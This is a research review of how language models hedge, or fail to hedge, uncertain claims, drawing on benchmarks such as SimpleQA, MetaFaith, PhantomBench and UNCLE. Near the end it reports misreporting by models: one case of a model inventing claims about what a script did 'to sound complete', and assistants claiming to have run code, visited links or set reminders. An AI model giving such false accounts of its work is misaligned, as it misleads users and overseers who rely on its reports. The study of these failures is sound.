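Tao and colleagues asked ten models the questions in SimpleQA, first plainly and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They used their mapper to turn the wording of the answers into a confidence score. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, hard enough that GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right.

Without the instruction, seven of the ten models had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.55, so their wording was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The instruction improved AUROC for all ten and raised the average from 0.56 to 0.68. The table shows six of the models and two other ways of getting a confidence score: asking the model for a number and comparing repeated answers.

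| AUROC on SimpleQA | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge | Stated number | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

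GPT-5's confidence numbers separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but its hedges were close to useless, even when the prompt asked for them. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly the opposite, with hedges that worked well when requested and numbers that were no better than chance. So a model with uninformative hedges may still be able to express how likely it is to be right in another form.

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need an explicit prompt to express it. That conclusion fits Claude Sonnet 4, whose AUROC rose by 0.20, much better than GPT-5, whose AUROC rose by only 0.02.

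Part of the improvement may also come from refusals, which raise Tao and colleagues' AUROC when the model refuses questions it would have got wrong. This could be why GPT-5 mini, asked plainly, reached 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, where it gets nearly 60% of questions right. Because Tao and colleagues count refusals and Sadi and colleagues leave them out, their averages for plain questions measure different things, even though both are 0.56.

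Calibration error, which Tao and colleagues calculate without refusals, also fell for all ten models. For Claude Sonnet 4 it went from 0.54 to 0.20, while for GPT-5 it stayed at 0.47. Refusals therefore aren't the whole explanation. But most answers on this test are wrong, so a model can also reduce its calibration error just by sounding less certain about everything.

The prompt clearly makes a difference, although these two measures can't show exactly how much of it comes from better-placed hedges. Few people add "hedge if you are unsure" to a question about a footballer's birthplace, so the results for plain questions are closer to what people see in ordinary use. The prompted results are better evidence of what a model can do when asked to hedge.

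### Hedges and the model's own confidence

In the *MetaFaith* benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared the decisiveness of models' answers with the models' intrinsic confidence. They gave sixteen models questions from ten data sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The models, all now old, were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and fourteen open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 families.

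When prompts didn't ask for uncertainty, the models' average cMFG (the faithfulness score that gives each level of confidence equal weight) was between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, and average decisiveness was often close to 1 even when a model's repeated answers disagreed. Liu and colleagues then tried four prompts that asked for uncertainty in different ways. When they used the best-scoring prompt for each data set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These averages are slightly inflated because they chose the prompts after seeing the scores. No single prompt was best for every model.

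Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples, personas and step-by-step instructions, didn't change the results much. The averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.66 on five models and three data sets.

Liu and colleagues describe the unprompted scores as worse than random decisiveness would produce, and most of the prompted scores are too. A model whose decisiveness was drawn at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67, as long as every level of confidence was represented. Putting "probably" in front of every answer would score 0.71. None of the sixteen models reached either score on average, even with its best prompts. The prompts made the models less uniformly certain, which raises cMFG by itself, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the models hedged the answers that warranted it.

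For fourteen of the sixteen models in the benchmark, the correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence was weak, between −0.22 and 0.23. Most of the models therefore did not hedge more on the kinds of question they were less sure about. These figures compare averages for whole data sets, so they can't show whether a model hedged more on the answers it was less sure about within a set.

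Bigger models were only slightly better. With the best prompts, Qwen2.5 scored 0.61 at 7 billion parameters and 0.62 at 72 billion. Methods for improving calibration against accuracy could make faithfulness worse. One of them, Fact-and-Reflection, has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, it reduced GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.21. A developer who tunes a model against an answer key therefore can't assume that the model's hedges will reflect its intrinsic confidence.

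All of these scores depend on how people interpret a hedge. Liu and Cohan instead interpret each hedge by how the model itself uses it. They told thirteen models to hedge when uncertain and tested them on eleven data sets.

Within a single data set, each model seemed to use hedges fairly consistently. A hedge's usual confidence level predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the same values to a different data set, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

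Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but mainly because the confidence levels of its different hedges varied by only about 8% of their average. If that average were 0.8, a typical hedge would differ from it by about 0.06, which is too little to help a reader. The order of its hedges was also inconsistent across data sets, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

Most of the other models kept a steadier order, but as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this often depended on the plain sentences. Without them, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.46 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, though it stayed at 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. If the main distinction is between hedging and not hedging, a crude code such as the one Sadi and colleagues used may lose less information than it seems to.

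The prompt also matters here because the models had instructions to hedge when uncertain. A plain sentence therefore suggested that the model was not uncertain or had not followed the instructions. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, a plain sentence may only have meant that nobody had asked for hedges. The difference between hedged and plain sentences could well be smaller in ordinary use.

The meaning of a hedge also changed with the difficulty of the task. For eight of the thirteen models, the correlation between a hedge's confidence level and the model's accuracy across data sets was 0.6 or more. The same "probably" therefore went with higher confidence on data sets where the model did well, so a reader who learned what the word meant on easy trivia would overestimate the model's confidence on hard mathematics.

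### Hesitation in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working is often full of doubt. Gani and colleagues scored how decisive each step of it was, so their results concern the working and not the short answer at the end. They used seven models and five data sets, but most of the detailed results come from QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

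Decisiveness fell when the questions became harder, but not by nearly as much as accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Decisiveness of the working |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, olympiad mathematics | 87% | 0.75 |
| QwQ-32B, very hard expert questions | 11% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, olympiad mathematics | 63% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, very hard expert questions | 6% | 0.68 |

A failed solution may contain only one wrong step, so a confident step in it isn't necessarily a mistake. The gap between the two columns therefore exaggerates the overconfidence. Still, a reader who judged the distilled model's solutions by their tone would have had little idea that 94% of its final answers to the expert questions were wrong.

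Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions that other researchers had trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the median response grew from about 800 tokens to more than 7,000, with much more hesitation and self-correction. The decisiveness of the models' wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen. But their intrinsic confidence, estimated from their hidden states, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 for Llama and from 0.91 to 0.93 for Qwen.

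This result rests on particular estimates of confidence, and the choice of estimate matters. Across all of Gani and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the decisiveness of a step and confidence in it was 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with hidden states and 0.16 with repeated sampling. The wording therefore seems to follow confidence moderately well by the first estimate but barely by the last. Prompts that ask for faithful uncertainty made the models more accurate but did not change the average faithfulness score much by any of the three estimates.

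Tao and colleagues found that the hedges in GPT-5's answers became more informative when the model used about 1,000 extra reasoning tokens per question, with or without an instruction to hedge. This seems to be the opposite of what Gani and colleagues found about reasoning, but the studies differ. Tao and colleagues gave one model more reasoning and checked its final answers against a key, whereas Gani and colleagues changed the training and compared the working with intrinsic confidence. Reasoning could easily help a model decide which answers to hedge while filling its working with doubts that mean little.

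### Choosing words for a given number

A model may hedge poorly for at least two reasons. It may estimate badly how likely its answer is to be right, or it may estimate this well but choose the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* isolates the choice of words by giving models the estimates. In one version of the task, nine models received 100 probability estimates for a catastrophic flood next year. They had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the flood was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

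GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on the first task, where a model gets 1 if its phrases always rise in step with the probabilities and it uses all seven phrases. Its choices were also close to published expert scales, with an average error of 0.08. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and most of the smaller models did much worse. Small models may therefore hedge badly partly because they match words to probabilities badly, but this is a less likely explanation for a model like GPT-5.4.

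In the second task, the models had to say how certain the forecast was, based on whether the 100 estimates clustered tightly around 35% or spread out widely. No model did well, and most answers were "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the spread. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and none exceeded 0.40. Stating the relevant values in the prompt did not help.

The scoring accounts for some of this. It penalises a model for leaving phrases unused, though avoiding "completely certain" is arguably sensible. It also measures certainty by the number of imaginary observations behind the forecast. When the researchers used the variance of the distribution instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

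The two tasks correspond to different kinds of hedge. "The strike probably began in 1911" is about how likely a claim is, while "I cannot confirm that there was a strike" is mostly about how much evidence there is. Models may be worse at the second kind if the flood results carry over, but that is far from certain because these models had to choose a phrase from a list every time. The experiment can't show whether they would have expressed doubt unprompted, or whether they can judge the evidence behind their own answers.

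### Willingness to answer in the newest models

None of these studies included Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. Recent figures on how often these models give wrong answers come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The original *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

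The main score, from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and ignores refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

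Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is roughly how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, not the share of all answers that were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

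Two of the leading models show how much this depends on willingness to answer. The estimates here assume that the headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which fits its description. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of the questions incorrectly and declines to answer, or answers only in part, on about 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it doesn't get right that it answers incorrectly, would then be about 69% (22 / 32). By the same reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or answers in part on more than a third. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but guesses far more often when it doesn't have the answer.

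A user who wants to avoid false answers would have good reason to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, but these figures don't measure how well either model's hedges track its accuracy. The formula has no category for hedged answers. If the graders judge such answers by their content, a model that wrote "probably" before every wrong answer and never before a correct one would get the same hallucination rate as a model that gave the same answers without hedging.

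## What models write after flagging a claim as unverifiable

A long answer can open with a doubt and then supply a date, a cause and a settlement, as the Dock Hill answer does. Few researchers have counted how often models do this. The closest evidence comes from questions about things that don't exist and from studies that grade long answers one fact at a time.

### False details in cautious answers

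For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen invented more than 60,000 terms and names. They made the terms by splicing or swapping technical words ("entermolecule chemistry") and the names by attaching a rare word to a common pattern ("Battle for Wagner"). They asked models whether each thing was real, what it meant, when it happened or first appeared, and where. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each reply was an abstention.

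A reply can pass as an abstention and still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from several models and found specific factual claims about related things in 23 of them (35.9%). They checked these claims on the web and found something false or invented in 11 of the 23 replies (47.8%), or 17.2% of all 64.

With only 64 replies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%, even if the replies were a random sample. Jung and Gonen also don't break down the 11 replies by model, so one or two weak models could account for most of them.

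Jung and Gonen's appendix has examples of replies that they mark as a mixture of appropriate doubt and invented content. Two of these answer a question about the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event. Mistral 7B wrote that the incident was not widely known, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt that there was any well-documented event of that name, but added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

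Unlike the Dock Hill details, which depend on the doubtful strike, the shuttle collision could have happened even if there was never a "Delta Air train crash". Mistral's caveat therefore doesn't cover the collision, even on a charitable reading. Jung and Gonen looked for claims about related things, so most of the replies they checked may be of this type. Their 17.2% is evidence that false detail can follow a caveat, but it isn't an estimate of how often models write hedge-then-elaborate answers.

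Some answers that hedge and then elaborate may not be counted as abstentions. Under the judge's instructions, a reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, questions the premise or answers a revised question. A reply fails if it describes the invented thing as real "without sufficient caveats or uncertainty". The instructions don't define "sufficient", so the Dock Hill answer could count as either an abstention or a failure.

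Jung and Gonen tested the judge on 120 replies, and it agreed with four human annotators about as well as any one of them agreed with the rest. This supports the overall rates, but it doesn't show how the judge handles mixed replies, which may have been rare in the test. Under a second prompt, which is used to sort replies by type, a reply also counts as an abstention if it breaks a name into parts and guesses at the name's meaning.

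*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar criterion. Its grading instructions describe a failure to abstain on a false-premise question as an answer that neither includes a disclaimer nor challenges the premise. Their example is "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A reply that questioned whether winged leopards exist and then gave their top speed would not clearly count as a failure.

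A model can have a low hallucination rate on PhantomBench and still make many false claims when it abstains. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the whole benchmark, at 7.3%. If 17.2% of its abstentions also contained something false, another 16% of its replies would contain false claims, more than twice the share counted as hallucinations. The 17.2% figure comes from 64 replies by a mixture of models, so this is only an illustration.

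### The same model, asked differently

PhantomBench's main finding is that a model may deny that an invented thing exists when asked directly, but describe it when asked what it means. The table shows how often six models treated invented things as real in tests with 1,060 terms and 1,200 named entities such as events and festivals.

| | Terms: is it real? | Terms: what does it mean? | Terms: when? | Entities: is it real? | Entities: what is it? | Entities: when? |
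|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 29% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 22% | 34% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 5% | 62% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 15% | 67% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 48% | 86% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 7% | 8% | 1% |

gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, accepted 4.1% of terms as real when asked whether they existed and 54.8% when asked what they meant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same year, the rate rose from 2.8% to 35.0%. Gemini's gap disappears for entities, because it accepted 29% of them as real even when asked directly whether they existed.

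Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to invent information when a question presupposes that its subject exists. This fits gpt-oss-20b, which accepted terms at a high rate for every question except the one about existence. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because that model accepted only 2% of terms when asked "When did the term first emerge?", which presupposes existence just as much as "What does it mean?" does. Llama 3.1 8B even accepted fewer terms when asked for a date than when asked whether the term existed.

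Questions about meaning are also harder to score, because a reader can often work out a reasonable meaning for a phrase that nobody has used. For example, a doctor could sensibly explain one of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", as a skin reaction to levamisole, which is a real drug. A model that gave this explanation without a caveat would probably count as hallucinating. Some of the 35% may therefore be reasonable interpretation, though it would be hard to say the same about a date for the Dock Hill strike.

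Dock Hill is one of 1,854 invented strikes, protests and similar events. When asked for the date of such an event, Gemma 3 12B treated it as real 64% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 4% of the time. Llama was also one of the models that most often abstained on real things, so its low rate isn't entirely due to recognising fakes.

Larger models and specialist models were not always more cautious. When asked where invented events and other entities were, Llama's 70B model treated them as real in 36% of replies, compared with 4% for the 8B model. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, treated invented legal terms as real in an average of 90% of replies, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, had a lower rate than its general counterpart, at 47% versus 90%.

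The results may also apply to obscure things that are real. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, abstention rates on invented things correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real things, but at only 0.322 with those on common things. This may not carry over to assistants with a search tool. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helped commercial assistants to abstain, probably because an invented name returned no matches, but they did not measure this.

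Each question was a separate prompt, so these rates show that models can be inconsistent from one answer to another, not that a model wrote "this term does not exist" and then defined it in the next sentence.

### Warnings that models then ignore

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) comes closer to measuring doubt and invention within the same answer. It tested programming models with requests for code that was theoretically impossible or that relied on plausible but nonexistent things. One type of failure was "hedged compliance", in which the model says that something is wrong with the request but carries it out anyway.

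The two oldest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, hedged 4% of their hallucinations, while the three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged 29%. Models that hallucinated less tended to hedge a larger share of their hallucinations, but the rank correlation was modest (−0.46, p = 0.06) and could be due to chance. For every model, the most common failure was to invent an answer without warning.

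The 4% and 29% are shares of failures, not of all requests, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that hedged false answers became more common. Suppose an old model fails on 80 of 100 requests and hedges 4% of those failures, while a newer one fails on 10 and hedges 29%. Each gives about three hedged but false answers per 100 requests. The newer model would be far safer overall, but a user who got a false answer from it would be more likely to see a warning first.

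These answers often included invented version numbers, troubleshooting tables or quotations from vendor manuals. A programmer who read past a warning could find what looked like documentation for a product that doesn't exist. But the test used requests that nobody could properly fulfil, so the 29% figure is weak evidence of how often the pattern appears in ordinary programming.

### Long answers to ordinary questions

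In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hedge the right facts when writing a paragraph about a real subject. They asked for paragraphs about people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects, and listed the facts each paragraph should cover. For the film *V for Vendetta*, these included the running time, the production designer and the awards it won. They also asked about each fact separately, to compare the one-line answer with the matching part of the paragraph.

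Yang and colleagues asked a model each short question five times. They counted a fact as known if at least one answer was correct and as unknown if all five were wrong. They then told the model to write the paragraph and to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o marked each fact in the paragraph as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

This gives a table with six cells, called a confusion matrix. Here is an invented example with 100 facts:

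| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60 | 7 | 3 | 70 |
| Unknown | 1 | 27 | 2 | 30 |

Yang and colleagues calculate five measures from such a table:

- Factual accuracy is the share of unhedged facts that are correct, here 61/95, or 64%.
- Uncertain accuracy is the share of hedged facts that the model did not know, here 2/5, or 40%.
- The known-to-correct rate is the share of known facts that the model states correctly, here 60/70, or 86%.
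- The unknown-to-uncertain rate is the share of unknown facts that the model hedges, here 2/30, or 7%.
- Expression accuracy is the share of all facts that are either known and correct or unknown and hedged, here 62/100, or 62%.

Expression accuracy can be fairly high even when a model hedges poorly. The model in the example hedged only 2 of its 30 unknown facts, and hedging none of them would have lowered its score by just two points.

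The real models were about this bad or worse. Of the ten, GPT-4 hedged the largest share of the facts it did not know in its paragraphs, at 6.0%, followed by Qwen2 7B at 4.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged 1.0% and Llama 3 70B 0.8%. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results may not describe current models.

The few hedges that did appear were often on facts the models knew. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 hedged about 7% of the facts in its paragraphs. Of these, 14% were unknown to it, about the same as the 15% of all facts that were unknown, so its hedges did not help identify the facts it did not know. Llama 3 70B placed its hedges better, since 40% of its hedged facts were unknown compared with 23% of all facts, but it hedged fewer than 1 fact in 100. Yang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether open or proprietary models hedged more accurately. Their introduction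 and published scores favour the open models, but their discussion of the results favours the proprietary ones.

The definition of "known" somewhat overstates how many of these hedges were misplaced. A fact counts as known if the model gives the right answer once in five attempts, and any hedge on it then counts as misplaced. But most readers would want a hedge on a fact that the model usually gets wrong.

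Models also hedged less when a fact was part of a paragraph than when they answered a question about that fact alone. For Mistral 7B, 14.3% of facts had a hedge only in the short answer, and 1.0% had one only in the paragraph. The real difference may be smaller, because the main results imply that the model hedged about 6% of its short answers and about 2% of the facts in its paragraphs. A test with one-line answers may therefore overestimate how often a model hedges the same facts in longer text.

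#### What training changed

Yang and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to hedge. Some methods only changed the prompt, for instance by adding ten sample answers that expressed doubt. Others trained the model in two stages, first to imitate answers with well-placed hedges, and then to prefer, from pairs of answers, the one that stated correct claims plainly and expressed doubt about incorrect ones.

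| Long answers | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly | Unhedged facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, told to hedge | 1.1% | 81.6% | 58.0% |
| with ten examples | 12.5% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| trained on short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| trained on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B, told to hedge | 2.2% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
| trained on long answers | 37.8% | 62.2% | 53.3% |

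Training on long answers raised the share of unknown facts that Llama hedged from 1.1% to 40.7%, but it also lowered the share of known facts that Llama stated correctly from 81.6% to 57.6%. Its expression accuracy, which combines the two, hardly changed (50.7% before and 51.1% after).

The last column shows that claims without a hedge became less reliable for Llama after training and barely changed for Mistral. This is the most discouraging result, because those claims should have become more reliable if the trained model had simply hedged its doubtful ones. Part of the reason may be that the grader marks a fact as incorrect if the paragraph never mentions it, so a model that learns to leave things out would lose points in this column.

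Training on short answers transferred poorly to paragraphs, while training on long answers also helped with short ones. After training on long answers, Llama hedged 71.3% of the unknown facts in short questions and still correctly answered 61.0% of the known ones. Prompting could make the model hedge far too much. When given a prompt containing pairs of sample answers, with and without hedges, Llama hedged 92.1% of unknown facts in short answers but correctly answered only 13.9% of the facts it knew.

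### A newer test, with sound

There doesn't seem to be an equally detailed test of how the text models of late 2026 hedge in long answers. The closest recent test is of models that take audio input. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) put 12,000 open-ended questions about audio clips to ten models. Half of the questions were about the clip itself, and half asked for outside knowledge, including details that no listener could establish from the clip, such as who recorded the sound of breaking glass and with which microphone. Some questions cited an invented source, such as the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" (a mridangam is an Indian drum).

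The grading is stricter than PhantomBench's about what follows a caveat. Seven researchers labelled 1,000 replies claim by claim, and had to flag any unsupported detail even if the main answer was right. Soi and colleagues used these labels to write the instructions for a judge model. In their example, the question is about violin technique in a clip of solo piano. The reply "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" is acceptable, but invented details about the violin are not.

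Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, hallucinated in 36.5% of its replies. Its rates on the knowledge questions were 35.2% for music, 18.3% for other sounds and 19.9% for speech. The researchers designed every question to elicit unsupported claims, so these rates are probably well above those for ordinary questions. They don't report how many of the hallucinated replies included a caveat, so the results don't show whether the model tends to express doubt before supplying unsupported detail.

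### How far a hedge reaches

These grading rules differ in how they treat a hedge's scope, which linguists have studied for years in scientific writing. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes two earlier projects, BioScope (2008) and CoNLL-2010, that separate whether a statement expresses uncertainty from which proposition the uncertainty affects. Both projects mark scope within single sentences, but the difficulty in the Dock Hill answer is whether the hedge in the first sentence covers the later ones.

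Suppose an answer contains a headline claim ("I think there was a strike at Dock Hill") and five details about the strike. The headline claim has a decisiveness of 0.4. The model's intrinsic confidence is 0.3 in the headline claim and 0.2 in each detail. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

If the hedge covers only the headline and the details sound certain, each detail has a decisiveness of 1:

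faithfulness = 1 − (0.1 + 5 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.32

If the hedge covers the whole answer, each detail has a decisiveness of 0.4:

faithfulness = 1 − (0.1 + 5 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.82

The words and the model's confidence are identical in both cases. The score changes by 0.5 depending on how the judge reads the first sentence, and each detail the hedge doesn't cover lowers it by 0.1. A judge that scored only the headline would give the answer 0.9.

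The answer could still score higher than 0.82, because the details are less likely than the strike itself. If each detail had a decisiveness of 0.2, the answer would score 0.98.

The score also depends on how researchers treat details that appear only once. If a model invents new details on each run, most of its repeated answers won't mention "about 400 men". Under the *MetaFaith* convention, a sample that doesn't mention a detail counts as half consistent, so confidence in this one would be close to 0.5 rather than 0.2. The two scores would then be about 0.57 and 0.90, so the method would score details that the model never repeats more leniently.

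An answer that opens with a caveat and then gives plainly stated details could look overconfident in UNCLE and suitably cautious in PhantomBench. UNCLE's grader looks for doubt in the statement about each fact, so it would probably count six plain facts after a general warning as six unhedged facts. Some of UNCLE's very low hedging rates could therefore come from models that put one caveat at the top, though Yang and colleagues don't report how common this was. PhantomBench's judge gives one verdict on the whole reply, so an opening caveat may be enough for all of it to count as cautious.

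### Caveats that get lost from sources

A model can also drop hedges or attributions when it summarises a source. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this in a task modelled on journalism. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025, they gave samples of 10, 100 or 300 of these documents to ChatGPT (with GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from documents the user uploads. They asked each tool five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

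Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The gap between the tools is only suggestive, because one author labelled all the answers, they covered a single topic, and the tools processed documents differently. The paper also appears to swap the answer counts for ChatGPT and Gemini in its results, but this doesn't affect the reported rates.

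The errors more often came from stating someone's opinion as fact than from inventing names or figures, which accounted for few of them. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. A reader can't tell from such an answer that this was one politician's opinion, and has no easy way to judge how far to trust it.

Adding a hedge did not always fix this. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without attributing the view to anyone. This sounds more careful than a flat assertion, but it gives a journalist no person or document to check. Such a hedge lowers decisiveness and could improve a faithfulness score, but an attribution such as "the senator argued" would be more useful.

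The tools also added descriptions that the documents did not support, for instance that an article was "written for a general audience". These additions are small, and a quick check of names and dates would miss them. Unlike the details of the Dock Hill strike, they could be checked against documents the tools had. So access to sources doesn't by itself stop a model from making claims that go beyond them.

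### Descriptions of the model itself

Readers often have no document or answer key against which to check a model's description of its own workings. The same is true of its explanations of its errors and its opening caveats. The caveats are useful only if they have some connection to the model's actual state.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers often treat people's reports of experience as the best available marker of consciousness, even though such reports can be wrong. It is much less clear that a model's statements about itself come from anything like introspection. A model could produce them simply because it has learned how people write about themselves, or how its developers want it to describe itself.

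*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a self-report's accuracy from its grounding, which is whether the report depends on the internal state it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. To test for grounding, the researchers alter a model's internal activity to represent a concept, a method called concept injection, and check whether its self-report changes accordingly.

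If researchers stimulate the part of a model that makes it write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" just because they have made that word more likely. For the answer to count as introspection, the model must have registered something about its own state before or while producing it. In the experiments, models sometimes reported their states accurately, but not consistently, and some apparent introspection was made up.

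*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tested whether instructing a model to keep attending to its own processing was enough to make it describe subjective experience, compared with three control conditions. As the title indicates, models did give such reports. If the wording of a prompt can produce them, a caveat such as "I can't be certain that I have experiences" does little to support the description that follows.

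A case from September 2026 shows how this problem can affect a model's explanation of its own mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results along with three unsupported claims about the design of the research, including a false account of what one script did. The model stated these claims in the same tone as the measured numbers.

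The researcher noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model about them and checked the source documents. The model then wrote that it had made the claims up, and that they were not errors of memory but "statements I invented to sound complete". The researcher could check what the script did but not this explanation, which was as fluent and specific as the false claims. This is one person's account of one session, so it can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

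### Ordinary use

No published study appears to measure how often models hedge a claim and then elaborate on it in ordinary use. The most direct evidence comes from tests that use invented names or impossible requests, which people ask about less often than researchers do. Estimating a rate would require randomly sampling real conversations, splitting the answers into individual claims, and deciding which claims depend on a point the model had already flagged as doubtful.

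The nearest evidence comes from real conversations with programming assistants. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes replies in which a model claimed to have done something it could not do. Models presented invented output as the result of running code, claimed to have visited links, and in one case confirmed having set a reminder. These claims are easier to check than claims about inner states, because the software either ran the code or did not.

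In some of these conversations, users challenged the false claim, but in others they made no comment. The replies contained no warning about it. Models also answered simple questions about algebra or short pieces of code without saying that they had not run a program. Many of those answers were probably correct, but the models did not explain how they had reached them.

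## Why a model continues after it has expressed doubt

A model may write "I cannot confirm that the strike took place" and then give a date for the strike. No experiment seems to have tested directly why some models do this. Researchers have proposed several causes for false answers in general, from signals inside the model to the way benchmarks award points. Some of these causes explain why a model sounds certain when it is wrong, but not why it adds details to a claim it has just called doubtful.

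### Recognising a name

There is good evidence that models can tell unfamiliar names from familiar ones, so an inability to do this probably isn't why they elaborate. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They examined the models' hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks these states into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

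Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features also affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly every question. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model decline only slightly less often, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

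The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. Attention heads are model components that copy information from earlier words, and some of them retrieve facts about a name. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name. A model that elaborates on an unfamiliar name may therefore retrieve even less information about it than usual.

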